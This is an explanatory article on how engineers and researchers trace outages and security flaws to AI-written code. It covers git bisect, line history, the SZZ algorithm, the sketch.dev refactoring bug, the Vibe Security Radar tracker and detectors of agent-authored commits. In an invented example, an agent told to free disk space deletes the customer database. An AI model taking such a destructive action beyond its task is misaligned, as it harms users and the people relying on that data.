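# Tracing software failures back to AI-generated code

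## What it means for AI-written code to cause an outage

An outage is a period in which a service stops working for its users. Tracing one to AI-generated code means establishing whether an AI wrote the change that broke the service, and whether the outage would have happened anyway if a person had written that change. Engineers can usually find the change, but it is harder to establish who or what wrote it. Establishing whether the authorship mattered is harder still, because engineers can't replay the same events with a change written by a person.

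AI-written code is code generated by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether or not a person later reviewed or edited it. This includes both a single line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool and a whole feature that an AI system built overnight. One change can easily contain both AI-written and human-written code.

### How a change reaches production

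Engineers at a large online service change its code throughout the day. To make a change, someone edits a copy of the files and saves the edit as a commit, which is a record of the change with a named author, a date and a short message about its purpose. Git, the standard tool for this, keeps every commit in order, so anyone with access can look up when a line last changed and under whose name.

The author next asks colleagues to accept the commit into the shared codebase. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, calls this request a pull request. A reviewer compares the old text with the new and either approves the change or sends it back. Meanwhile, automated tests run the new code on cases whose right answers the team already knows. Many teams set up their main copy of the code so that nobody can add, or "merge", a change until a reviewer has approved it and the tests have passed.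 The last step is deployment, when the new version goes to production, the machines that serve real users. Careful teams send it to a few machines first and watch the error rate, so that they can quickly return to the old version if it rises.

A service can go down even when everyone involved does their job. Reviewers overlook things, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Some defects are latent, meaning they have no effect on running software for months until a particular date, input or level of traffic triggers them. A faulty configuration change, such as raising a memory limit or editing a list of permitted addresses, can take down a service as completely as a faulty code change.

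Teams also built these controls around a person who stays with the change, as *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out. A reviewer's colleague will still be there next month to explain what they did and why. When an AI system writes the change, its session ends and the reviewer has no colleague to ask.

### Where AI enters

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) sorts AI coding tools by how much code they produce at a time. Completion tools suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion. Assistants produce a whole function or file on request, which the programmer then revises and fits into the codebase, often by pasting it from a chat window. Coding agents carry out a task by reading the codebase, editing files, running the tests and submitting the finished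 change, with little or no human typing.

These routes differ in how easily the code can be traced to a model. A person normally commits a completed line or a pasted function under their own name, and the commit need not show that a model wrote it. An agent that opens its own pull request often does so from a recognisable account or with a recognisable label. This allowed Li and colleagues to count 456,535 pull requests from five agents on GitHub by 22 June 2025. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 411,621 of these, although it had been available for little more than five weeks.

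The volume has since grown a great deal. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own model, Claude, internally, puts GitHub's traffic at about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Anthropic's engineers used to copy snippets out of a chatbot; their agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Human review has become a bottleneck there, which the company has partly addressed with an automated Claude reviewer that reads each proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic found in retrospect that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It attributes the code that contained those bugs to its engineers.

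*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty AI-written change in librealsense, Intel's public software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, replaced a plain number in a performance-test script with a named constant, a common way of tidying code. It never defined the constant, so the script hit an error when it reached that line. No service went down, but the mistake stayed in the codebase for over three weeks, until a human maintainer added the missing definition. The case is unusually easy to attribute because the commit's own data showed Copilot's involvement. Liu and colleagues chose their sample for that property, and they note that elsewhere human and AI code are often mixed and the AI may leave no reliable trace.

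### How much code AI writes

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). A year before Pichai's statement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a rougher estimate at a Meta conference. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, quotes him as saying that AI wrote "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories. Anthropic reports a share of more than 80% for May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing 100% of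 his code.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked or read as a rise from 20% to 100%. Pichai's figure is a share of new code, while Nadella's is a share of the code already in the repositories, which includes years of work from before the tools existed. Kainan and Hershman take Nadella's remark to cover only some of those repositories. A company could switch to writing all its new code with AI and still report a modest share by Nadella's measure a year later. This distinction is easy to miss, and even Liu and colleagues cite Microsoft's figure as a share of new code. Cherny's 100% describes the work of one engineer, who isn't typical.

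Anthropic explains in a footnote that its 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also said 90% or more in public, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is on the low side because the attribution system has gaps and because the remaining lines include text that other software generated automatically, which no human wrote either. So even the company that builds the coding agent, and whose staff use it all day, cannot tell for every line whether its model wrote it.

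Most companies explain less about how they arrive at their figures. When Google's figure was a little over 30%, Business Today's *30% of Microsoft's code is now AI-generated, says CEO Satya Nadella* noted that it was unclear how companies defined or measured such shares. Surveys use other definitions, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites two surveys alongside Google's number. In one, by the code-checking company Sonar, 979 respondents who already used AI at work estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In the other, for the monitoring company New Relic, 67% of 200 American managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly output between 51% and 75%, including code that AI had "significantly refactored", or restructured. EconoTimes warns that averaging such figures would not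 produce a share for the industry.

Google may not publish a newer figure. In October 2026, Pichai said that the percentage was no longer relevant there and that the company now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). That is a reasonable way to run a company, but outsiders lose one of the few public indications of how much AI-written code is in use.

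None of these shares measures how many outages AI causes. If AI writes 75% of a company's new code, and does so as reliably as the staff, about 75% of the faulty changes in that code will be AI-written even though AI has made nothing worse. As AI's share of the code rises, it becomes less informative to know that AI wrote the change behind a particular outage.

### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that AI caused an outage may mean any of four things. The examples are invented.

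- An AI wrote the faulty code. A coding agent writes the billing routine for an online shop without allowing for leap years, and on 29 February every checkout fails.
- An AI agent took a harmful action on a live system. An engineer tells an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the customer database.
- A person acted on wrong AI advice. A chatbot's answer describes a security setting as safe to switch off; an engineer switches it off herself, and nobody can log in.
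- AI found so many flaws that hurried patches broke things. A model turns up 300 security flaws in a week, the team skips its usual trial period to fix them all, and one of the fixes cuts off payments.

Only the leap-year failure has to involve AI-written code, and an investigator can look for that code in the commit history. The deleted database may involve only a command and no faulty change, so the evidence is in the logs of what the agent ran and what permissions it held. In the bad-advice case, every record will correctly show that the engineer changed the setting. Evidence of the AI's role is limited to her chat history, if she kept it, and whatever she is willing to tell investigators. In the case of the hurried patch, a person may have written all the code that failed, and AI contributed only by adding to the workload.

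Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, and that defenders' difficulty has shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Some people have suggested hurried patching as an explanation for the outages of November 2026, which are covered in a separate section below.

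The claims also have different remedies. Better review might have caught the leap-year bug, but it would not have protected the database, where the agent should not have had permission to delete anything. Two of the claims can be true at once, for example if an agent writes the hurried patch. A company can also truthfully deny one claim when another is true, such as by saying "No AI-written code was involved" after an AI agent deleted the database. The dispute over Amazon's outages, discussed later under postmortems, is partly about which claim applies.

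### The chain of attribution

If the AI's authorship did make the difference in the leap-year failure, several things would have to go right before the outside world learned of it. Engineers have to find the faulty change among the thousands released in the preceding months. They then have to establish that a model wrote it, although the commit may carry only the name of the employee who accepted it. Someone has to judge whether the authorship mattered, which is hard here because human programmers have long made leap-year mistakes too. The company then has to include the finding in its postmortem, the written review of the incident, and keep it there when it publishes the review. Finally, someone outside the company, perhaps a researcher or the keeper of an incident register, has to record the case in a form that others can find and learn from.

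A case is lost if any one of these links fails. The table starts with 100 outages in which AI authorship made the difference and applies a moderate loss at each step. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates, and each is the share of remaining cases that pass that step.

| Link | Share that gets through | Outages left of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers find the faulty change | 90% | 90 |
| They establish that an AI wrote it | 70% | 63 |
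| They judge correctly that this mattered | 60% | 38 |
| They write it in the postmortem | 70% | 26 |
| The company publishes the finding | 50% | 13 |
| Others record it and learn from it | 70% | 9 |

Multiplying the links gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.09. No single link loses more than half of the outages that reach it, but together they lose about nine in ten, even if nobody hides anything. Repairing one link would still leave most outages uncounted. If every line of code carried a perfect record of its author, the 70% in the second row would become 100%, but the final count would rise only from 9 to 13.

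At these rates, and if the cases are independent of each other, ten real AI-caused outages would leave no trace in the public record about 38% of the time. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that no such outages happened, but it isn't evidence that any did. The table also leaves out false attributions. A journalist or an angry customer can blame AI for an outage without going through any of the links, and some of the cases that become public that way will be wrong.

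## Finding the change that broke the system

During an outage, engineers try to restore the service before explaining what happened, and that work produces much of the evidence about the faulty change. They start with a timeline, using monitoring graphs to find when errors began to rise and deployment logs to find what went live shortly before. If an online shop's checkout starts failing at 14:07 and the team deployed a new version at 14:02, they will suspect that version first. This timing is weaker evidence at a company that deploys every few minutes, because some version will nearly always have gone out just before the errors began.

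The quickest test is a rollback, in which engineers restore the previous version and watch the error rate. It also saves them from writing a repair under pressure, and repairs often go wrong. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, estimated that 23.7% of fixes to the programming tool Eclipse led to a further fix, compared with 8.1% of other changes. The gap was much smaller in the Mozilla browser project (45.2% compared with 38.1%).

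If the errors stop after a rollback, the fault was probably in the new version. But a rollback also restarts the programs, and a restart alone can clear a stuck process or free up memory for a while. Even if the new version is at fault, it may contain dozens of commits to search through. In *From Vibes to Outages*, a talk for reliability engineers, Kalache (2025) listed large batch deployments among the effects of AI-assisted coding that make debugging harder.

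### Searching the commits

Engineers can narrow a bug from a release to a single commit with `git bisect`, which Git's manual describes as a binary search. An engineer names one version that has the bug and an older one that doesn't. Git then selects a commit about halfway between them, and the engineer builds and tests it. If the bug is present, that commit or an earlier one introduced it; otherwise, a later one did. Each test rules out about half of the remaining commits.

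Each test halves the number of suspect commits, so narrowing 1,000 down to one takes ten tests. Searching *n* commits takes about log₂ *n* tests. If each build and test takes six minutes, searching 1,000 commits takes an hour, whereas testing all of them would take more than four days. Doubling the number of commits adds only one test, and a million commits need only 20. The large number of commits that coding agents produce therefore does little to slow the search.

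The harder requirement is a test that reliably separates good versions from bad ones. Suppose the test misses the bug one time in ten. A single miss sends the search into the wrong half, and over ten steps the chance of ending at the right commit drops to about 60%. Many outages appear only under real traffic, so engineers may have no reliable test for them. Engineers can skip old versions that won't build, but if a skipped version is next to the faulty one, Git can't identify which of the two introduced the bug.

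Bisect also identifies only the commit, so somebody still has to find the fault inside it. When an agent submits a whole feature as one commit, that can mean reading thousands of lines. The commit history doesn't show how the agent arrived at them, either. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line tool written entirely by Claude over 210 commits. In 14.3% of the steps in which Claude generated code, it made a real error that the tests caught before anything was committed. These errors don't appear in the commit history, so Leith had to recover them from the session transcripts.

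### Line history

Engineers who already know which line is wrong can skip the search and run `git blame`, which prints a file with the commit, author and date of the last change beside every line. Researchers also use it, including the Georgia Tech team that tracks security flaws in AI-written code.

`git blame` shows the last commit to change each line, which may not be the one that made it wrong. If someone reformats a file, for example by changing its indentation, their name replaces the original author's on every affected line. Moving code to another file has the same effect. Git has options for both problems, but an investigator has to know to use them. `--ignore-rev` skips a named commit, and `-C` looks for code that came from other files, by default only where at least 40 letters and digits match. `git blame` also doesn't show deleted lines, and the Git manual lists other commands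 for finding those.

### The SZZ algorithm

Researchers who want to study thousands of bugs can't investigate each one by hand. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller automated the work in 2005, and their method, now called SZZ after their initials, became standard. Among other things, they used it to find the day of the week on which programmers made the most changes that later needed fixing, which was Friday in both projects they studied. Researchers could compare AI-written changes with human ones in the same way, provided that the method identifies the right commits.

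SZZ works backwards from a repair:

1. Find a bug report and the commit that fixed the bug, usually by looking for the report's number in commit messages.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. In the version just before the fix, use line history to find the commit that last touched each of those lines.
4. Discard any commit made after users reported the bug, unless there is other evidence against it, such as its being a failed earlier attempt at a fix.

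Śliwerski and colleagues illustrate this with a file called `Foo.java` and a bug that someone reported on 3 April 2003. The later fix changed lines 20 and 40 and deleted line 60. Line history for the version before the fix gives three candidates:

| Line | Code | Last changed by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | `return i/0;` | John | 12 February |
| 40 | `return 42;` | Kate | 23 May |
| 60 | `int i=0;` | Mary | 10 June |

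Kate and Mary made their changes after the problem was reported, so those changes can't have caused it. That leaves John's commit, which divides a number by zero.

The procedure depends on what developers wrote down. In one Eclipse commit the developer typed bug number 53784 instead of 53284, which links the fix to the wrong report. Śliwerski and colleagues could connect only 47% of fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla to a change. The method also has the weaknesses of line history. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes variants that try to ignore comments, formatting, merges and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

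Such filters don't help when the bug is missing code. If a function crashes on empty input because nobody wrote a check for it, the fix adds a check and deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. Researchers call such commits ghost commits. A bug can also originate in a different file from the one the fix changes. In one Linux case, a commit changed a constant that several files shared, so each of them had to convert its units, but the commit missed one file. The later fix corrected only that file, whose line history doesn't contain the faulty commit.

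### How often the tracing is right

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a good place to measure this, because since 2013 its developers have labelled many fixes with the commit that introduced the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 labelled fixes. All six had an F1 score of around 0.50, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged commits that introduced a bug, with recall, the share of bug-introducing commits that the method finds. Ghost commits made up 17.47% of the fixes. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds the remaining cases in which the bug came from another file, and concludes that nearly a quarter of the faulty commits can't be traced by methods based on blame.

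AI agents have improved on this a good deal. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) gave a coding agent the fix, its commit message and the history of every file the fix changed, and told the agent to find the commit that introduced the bug. The table compares the agent's F1 scores with those of the original algorithm and LLM4SZZ, the best earlier method. LLM4SZZ has a language model judge the candidate commits from line history.

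| Source of the bug fixes | Original SZZ (2005) | LLM4SZZ (2025) | Agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| GitHub projects in C and C++ | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| GitHub projects in Java | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Apache projects | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The agent takes short snippets from the fix, usually about 20 characters long, and searches the old commits for them. This also works for many bugs caused by missing code. For example, one kernel fix only added a missing check on a function, so the agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that had created the function. On 100 kernel fixes published after the model's training data ended, the agent identified the right commit 87 times, at an average cost of $0.38. In four of the 13 failures, the bug came from a file that the fix didn't change, so the right commit was never among the candidates.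 The model was Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and stronger models have since been released.

These scores probably overstate how well every method works, since the test cases are bugs whose origin a developer could name. The labels are also imperfect. Lyu and colleagues checked 383 of them for the kernel study and found that 81% clearly pointed to the cause. Each method also needs a finished fix, which engineers don't have during an outage. Risse and Böhme leave open whether an agent could work from a crash report or a monitoring alert instead.

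### The sketch.dev outages

In July 2025 the website sketch.dev went down several times, and Bold Software, the company behind it, traced the outages to code that a language model had written. Its product, Sketch, was itself a coding agent, which the company has since replaced with one called Shelley. The engineers at first suspected their database queries, which was reasonable but wrong.

The fault was a single word. As Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) recounts, a model had been refactoring the code, and while moving a block from one file to another it changed a `break` to a `continue`. In a loop, `break` means stop and leave, while `continue` means go straight to the next round. This invented loop has the same shape:

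```
repeat:
    request the next page of results
    if the request failed:
        log the error
        break
    process the page
    if this was the last page:
        break
```

The original `break` ends the loop after a failed request is logged once. If it is changed to `continue`, the program logs the error and immediately retries for as long as the request fails. At sketch.dev, this change caused an infinite loop that crashed the system. The changed word was in the error-handling code, so it had no effect until an error occurred. The new version could therefore run normally at first, which makes this kind of fault hard to connect with its deployment.

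A person had reviewed the change. Git shows moved code as a block of deleted lines in red and a block of added lines in green, and the reviewer has to spot any difference between them. In a postmortem passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, the engineers describe "a sea of green and red that's otherwise mostly identical". They add that Git can recognise a whole file that someone has moved and edited, but not a block within a file.

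The engineers had seen this kind of mistake long before language models, but they thought coding agents made it more likely because of how agents edit. A person moves code by cutting and pasting, so any difference afterwards is deliberate. An agent writes one patch to delete the old text and another to insert the new text, which it has to write out again and can get wrong. To fix this, the company gave Sketch a clipboard so that it could copy text exactly. The changelog for NewReleases' *boldsoftware/sketch v0.0.28* lists this as "add clipboard support to patch tool".

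flyingpenguin objects that people reviewed, merged and deployed the code, and that the company should have improved its review instead of restricting the tool. A commenter on Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review rather than automated tests. Both are arguments about responsibility and remedies, and neither disputes which edit was at fault. The diagnosis itself rests on the company's own account. The changelog confirms only that the remedy went in.

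Several things made this case easy to trace. The team was small and the change was recent, so the investigators still remembered what they had been working on. They knew that an agent had made the edit, and because they had built an agent themselves, they could explain how it went wrong. The fault was a single visible word in one commit. The company was also willing to publish, even though it sells a coding agent and had an obvious reason not to. Few outages at large companies will have all of these features, so this case is a poor guide to how often AI-written code causes outages elsewhere.

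### Where the search breaks down

The quick methods don't work on latent defects. In the leap-year example, the shop's checkout may fail years after the faulty commit. The timeline is misleading because it points to whatever the team deployed that morning, and rolling back doesn't help because the previous version has the same fault. Latent defects can also surface within months. One of the outages of November 2026, at Microsoft 365, came from a defect that had been dormant since July. Bisect can still find an old defect if engineers work out the trigger and recreate it, for example by setting a test machine's clock to 29 February, but without the trigger every version passes the test.

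Sometimes no single change is at fault. Suppose one commit makes the shop's software retry each failed request three times, and another shortens the time it waits for an answer from ten seconds to one. Either change is harmless alone, but with both in place, a brief slowdown in the payment system makes requests time out and the software send up to four times as many. Bisect will identify whichever commit came second, because the failure first appears there. If a person wrote the retries and an agent wrote the shorter wait, the merge order determines whether the failure is traced to human or AI-written code, and either result leaves out half of the cause. In the kernel study, nine of the 383 labels the researchers checked pointed to a commit whose bug emerged only because of changes elsewhere.

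Failures from load are even harder to trace to a commit. In *Local Reasoning*, Meiklejohn describes a social app called Zabriskie that collapsed in front of its largest crowd while its automated health checks reported no problem. Coding agents write the whole implementation and Meiklejohn doesn't read it, so the code is known to be AI-generated. But the post says "scale is a property of sums". Many small demands, each acceptable where it was added, can together exceed what the system can bear. On 27 April 2026, pull requests disappeared from GitHub's website during a six-hour outage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* attributes the outage to an overloaded search cluster, under a headline that blames load from AI for GitHub's problems. If the headline is right, AI contributed through traffic, and GitHub's commit history would not show it.

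In other cases the code hasn't changed at all, so an investigator who searches only the commits could miss the cause. A customer record with an unexpected blank field can crash a program that has run unmodified for years. Configuration is traceable when teams keep it in Git, but an engineer who changes a setting through a web page leaves at most an entry in an audit log. Hardware can also trigger a failure. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration had to ground flights after connection attempts saturated one of its networks. According to Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, the working hypothesis was that a newly installed router in El Dorado, Arkansas, had caused this.

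Most software also depends on code from outside the company, and Rosa and colleagues note that SZZ cannot detect bugs that come from such dependencies. If the shop uses an open-source library, its engineers can see in their own history when they moved to a new version, then continue the search in the library's public commits. With a commercial library, they may see only that version 4.1 became version 4.2. With a payment service that runs on the provider's machines, they may not see even that, because the provider can change its code without the shop changing anything. The engineers can then establish that the service failed, but only the provider can find the faulty commit and investigate who or what wrote it.

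## Finding out whether a person or an AI wrote it

Once engineers have found the faulty commit, they can read its author's name and email address. Git copies both from the settings of the machine that made the commit without checking them, so the name shows only whose account submitted the change. The name was a fair guide to who wrote the code when programmers typed most of it themselves, but now the same name can appear on code that a language model generated.

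### What the commit history leaves out

Git doesn't record which code came from accepted completions or pasted chatbot output. If a programmer rewrites half of a model's draft before committing it, Git stores only the final text.

Many coding agents also run on a programmer's computer and commit under the programmer's name. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to translate a mathematical proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Language models wrote all 2,778 commits, but only 788 of them (28.4%) carry any mark of an AI. The other 1,990 look like the work of people. Nobody had tried to hide the agents, which at first used whatever Git settings were on the developers' machines. The team later gave them their own identities.

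Of the marked commits, 464 came from accounts named after agents. The other 324 had a commit trailer, a structured line at the end of the message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Whether a tool adds a trailer depends on its settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and that the coding tool Cursor lets users or administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so identical uses of Copilot one release apart could leave different records.

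A trailer can also disappear when a team merges the work. Many teams "squash" a pull request, which combines all its commits into one with a single main author, even if a person and an agent both contributed. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), whether the original trailers survive depends on how the team writes the new commit message.

Signatures can also appear to credit an AI with work that a person did. Segal and colleagues searched for AI credits in commits cited by public security notices and matched 498 notices. They discarded 29 because the supposed AI was one of two human contributors with the first name Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent. Even a genuine signature doesn't mean that the agent did the work. For *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a researcher read 325 pull requests that a widely used dataset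 credits to agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, people had made them in 6.2%, and 21.8% were mixed.

### One line, several authors

Even a single line of code can have mixed authorship. Suppose the online shop from the leap-year example sells yearly subscriptions, and one line of its code calculates each subscription's renewal date. Three employees change that line over a few months.

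| Step | What happens | The line afterwards | Name in Git |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana types the first version | `return start + timedelta(days=365)` | Ana |
| 2 | Ana asks a chatbot to keep renewals on the same calendar date, and pastes its answer | `return start.replace(year=start.year + 1)` | Ana |
| 3 | Ben edits the line by hand to allow longer plans | `return start.replace(year=start.year + years)` | Ben |
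| 4 | An agent on Chloe's laptop renames the variables | `return signup.replace(year=signup.year + term)` | Chloe |

On 29 February 2028, a customer buys a one-year plan. The program tries to create the date 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and the checkout fails.

`git blame` attributes the line to Chloe, but she typed none of it, and her agent changed only the variable names. Ana's original version would not have crashed, but its renewal dates were off by a day around leap years, so she asked for a new one. The chatbot introduced the fault in that new version at step 2, and Ana committed it under her own name. Ben then edited the faulty expression by hand without noticing the problem. "Who wrote this line?" could mean who produced its current wording, who introduced the fault or who last read it closely, and each question has a different answer.

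Counting unchanged lines can miss an AI's contribution. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, tags each line as the agent's or as already present, then measures the share of the agent's lines that the person kept unchanged. If Ana had used an agent at step 2, Ben's small edit to the agent's only line would have brought that share to zero, even though most of the characters and the fault would still be the agent's. Under a rule that ignores later edits, the line would count as AI-written from step 2 onward. That rule is clear, but an investigator can apply it only by checking Ana's chat history or relying on her memory.

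Developers may not remember which code an AI wrote. In *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers in their twenties, who said they had trouble telling AI-generated code from their own with existing tools. One found it annoying when new AI output got mixed in with their uncommitted work. Another wanted a tool that would mark AI-generated sections and show the prompts behind them. A third tended to forget what they had done after long sessions with Claude Code. This developer had tried to commit after every AI change, which would have separated the AI's code from their own, but often forgot.

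The sample is small, and the researchers didn't test how well anyone could identify their own code. Still, these developers were talking about work in progress, whereas an investigator after an outage may be asking about a line of code written last year.

### The Vibe Security Radar

Despite these gaps, security researchers have tried to count AI-written faults in public code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of security flaws that began in May 2025. "Vibe coding" means building software by prompting an AI and paying little attention to the code. The tracker doesn't cover outages, but the problem of attribution is the same. Security flaws also have a better public record, since the advisories published about them often link to the commits that fixed them.

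According to the Vibe Security Radar's description of its method, the tracker works backwards from the fix:

1. It loads advisories from public databases and looks for each fix, first through links in the advisory and then by searching GitHub.
2. It runs line history on the security-relevant files that the fix changed, in the manner of SZZ, to find the commits that introduced the flaw.
3. It checks those commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as trailers and bot email addresses. It ignores ordinary automation, such as programs that update dependencies.
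4. A language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judges whether each AI-signed commit introduced it. The tracker drops the case if none of them probably did.

One case that passed is a flaw in the program MyTube that let outsiders gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. The line history of the flawed code led to a commit with Claude Code's signature.

The team had confirmed 74 cases by 20 March 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives the total for 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the monthly figures for 2026.

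| Period | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| 2025, from May | about 18 |
| January 2026 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026 (to the 20th) | 35 |

Four days later the dashboard stood at 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

The number of advisories was also growing quickly during the two months when the count rose from 6 to 35. Segal and colleagues counted at most 422 reviewed advisories on GitHub in any month of 2025, and between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. With that many more flaws to examine, the tracker would have found more AI-written ones even if AI's share had stayed the same.

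The total of 78 is also too low. The team had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% came with a fix, so about 35,600 could never have produced a case. Line history finds nothing when a fix only adds code, and many security flaws are missing checks. Commits without a signature are then excluded, even if an AI wrote them. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the remaining advisories were cases in which the team "could not detect AI involvement", not evidence of human authorship.

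Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. The estimate draws on projects such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. Its developers rely heavily on AI but have removed most traces of it, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. The multiplier is an informed guess. Even if AI wrote all the flawed code in OpenClaw, the project is unusual, and its ratio of confirmed to actual cases may not hold elsewhere.

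Zhao also argues that the low count can't mean that AI code is safe. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so 74 flaws out of some 50,000 would make AI-written code far safer than human code, which Zhao doesn't find credible. But many advisories in early 2026 concerned code that people wrote before coding agents existed, so the count would fall well short of 4% even if the tracker could identify every AI-written line. Zhao is right that the count doesn't show AI code to be safe, but we can't tell how many cases are missing by comparing it with the share of commits.

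Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, followed by Copilot with four and Devin with two. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that this is mostly because Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. In fact, Claude Code always leaves one only for users who keep the default setting. Segal and colleagues found that the same tool led among repairs. Of 448 advisories whose cited commits openly credit an AI, 306 (68%) credit Claude. A popular tool that signs its commits will lead counts of both flaws and fixes, and neither ranking shows how reliable its code is. If developers compare tools by such counts, a company whose tool signs every commit will look worse than one whose tool leaves no trace.

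The share of advisories with any AI evidence in a cited commit rose from 1.0% in 2025 to between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September 2026. Nearly all of the direct credits were in commit messages, and only four of the 448 were based on the name of a bot account. Most of the evidence is therefore text that a developer can delete before committing.

### Recognising an AI by its style

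Zhao's team wants to identify AI code from patterns in the code, such as how variables are named and errors are handled. People already try to do this by reading the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment that it was likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the comment. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted the code. The commits carried no signature, and the public record doesn't show who was right.

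Stylometry, which identifies authors by their habits, has a long record with human programmers, whose code is quite distinctive. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tested whether it works on coding agents, using 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 labelled as human. Before training, Ghaleb removed trailers, links and the tools' names so that the system couldn't use them to identify the author.

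AgenTag turns each pull request into a list of numbers representing its title, description, commit messages, code, and features such as size and timing. It then learns to place requests from the same agent close together. It attributes a new request to the agent whose typical position is nearest. Its F1 score is 0.96, although almost two-thirds of the sample came from OpenAI's Codex, the easiest agent to recognise. The score falls to 0.84 if each agent counts equally, and is only 0.56 for Claude Code.

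Telling AI pull requests from human ones is harder. AgenTag reaches an F1 of 0.89 on a sample with equal numbers of each. It reaches 0.85 from the description alone, but only 0.65 from the code alone. Agents are recognizable by how they describe their work. Codex writes very short messages, Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Claude Code writes a summary followed by detailed bullet points. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and none added much.

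The description of a code change is weak evidence of who wrote the code, because it is easy to change and doesn't show who wrote a particular line. Code written by hand could be mistaken for an agent's if the programmer had a model write the commit message, and an agent's code could pass as a person's if the agent was told to write short, plain messages.

A detector may also encounter agents it wasn't trained on. Ghaleb trained AgenTag on four agents and tested whether it would recognise a fifth as unfamiliar. Its AUC was 0.84, meaning it had an 84% chance of ranking a random request from the unfamiliar agent as stranger than a random one from a familiar agent; guessing would give 50%. AgenTag can add the new agent to its list without retraining if it has ten labelled examples. But the test compared only agents, so it doesn't show that AgenTag can tell a new agent from a person.

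Ghaleb also found that at least 334 of the 6,618 pull requests in the "human" sample, or 5%, contained an explicit AI credit. Many more may have involved AI without crediting it, which makes any detector trained on such data hard to evaluate.

Horikawa and colleagues ran a harder test that was closer to an investigator's task. They collected 7.8 million individual commits from 1,226 projects, masked the signatures, and tested detectors on projects that were not in the training data. They kept the real proportion of agent commits, which was 5.9% of the recent commits in the test. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were labelled as an agent's, and it missed half of the agents' commits. Some of the apparent false alarms may be AI-written commits without a signature, so the true precision could be higher.

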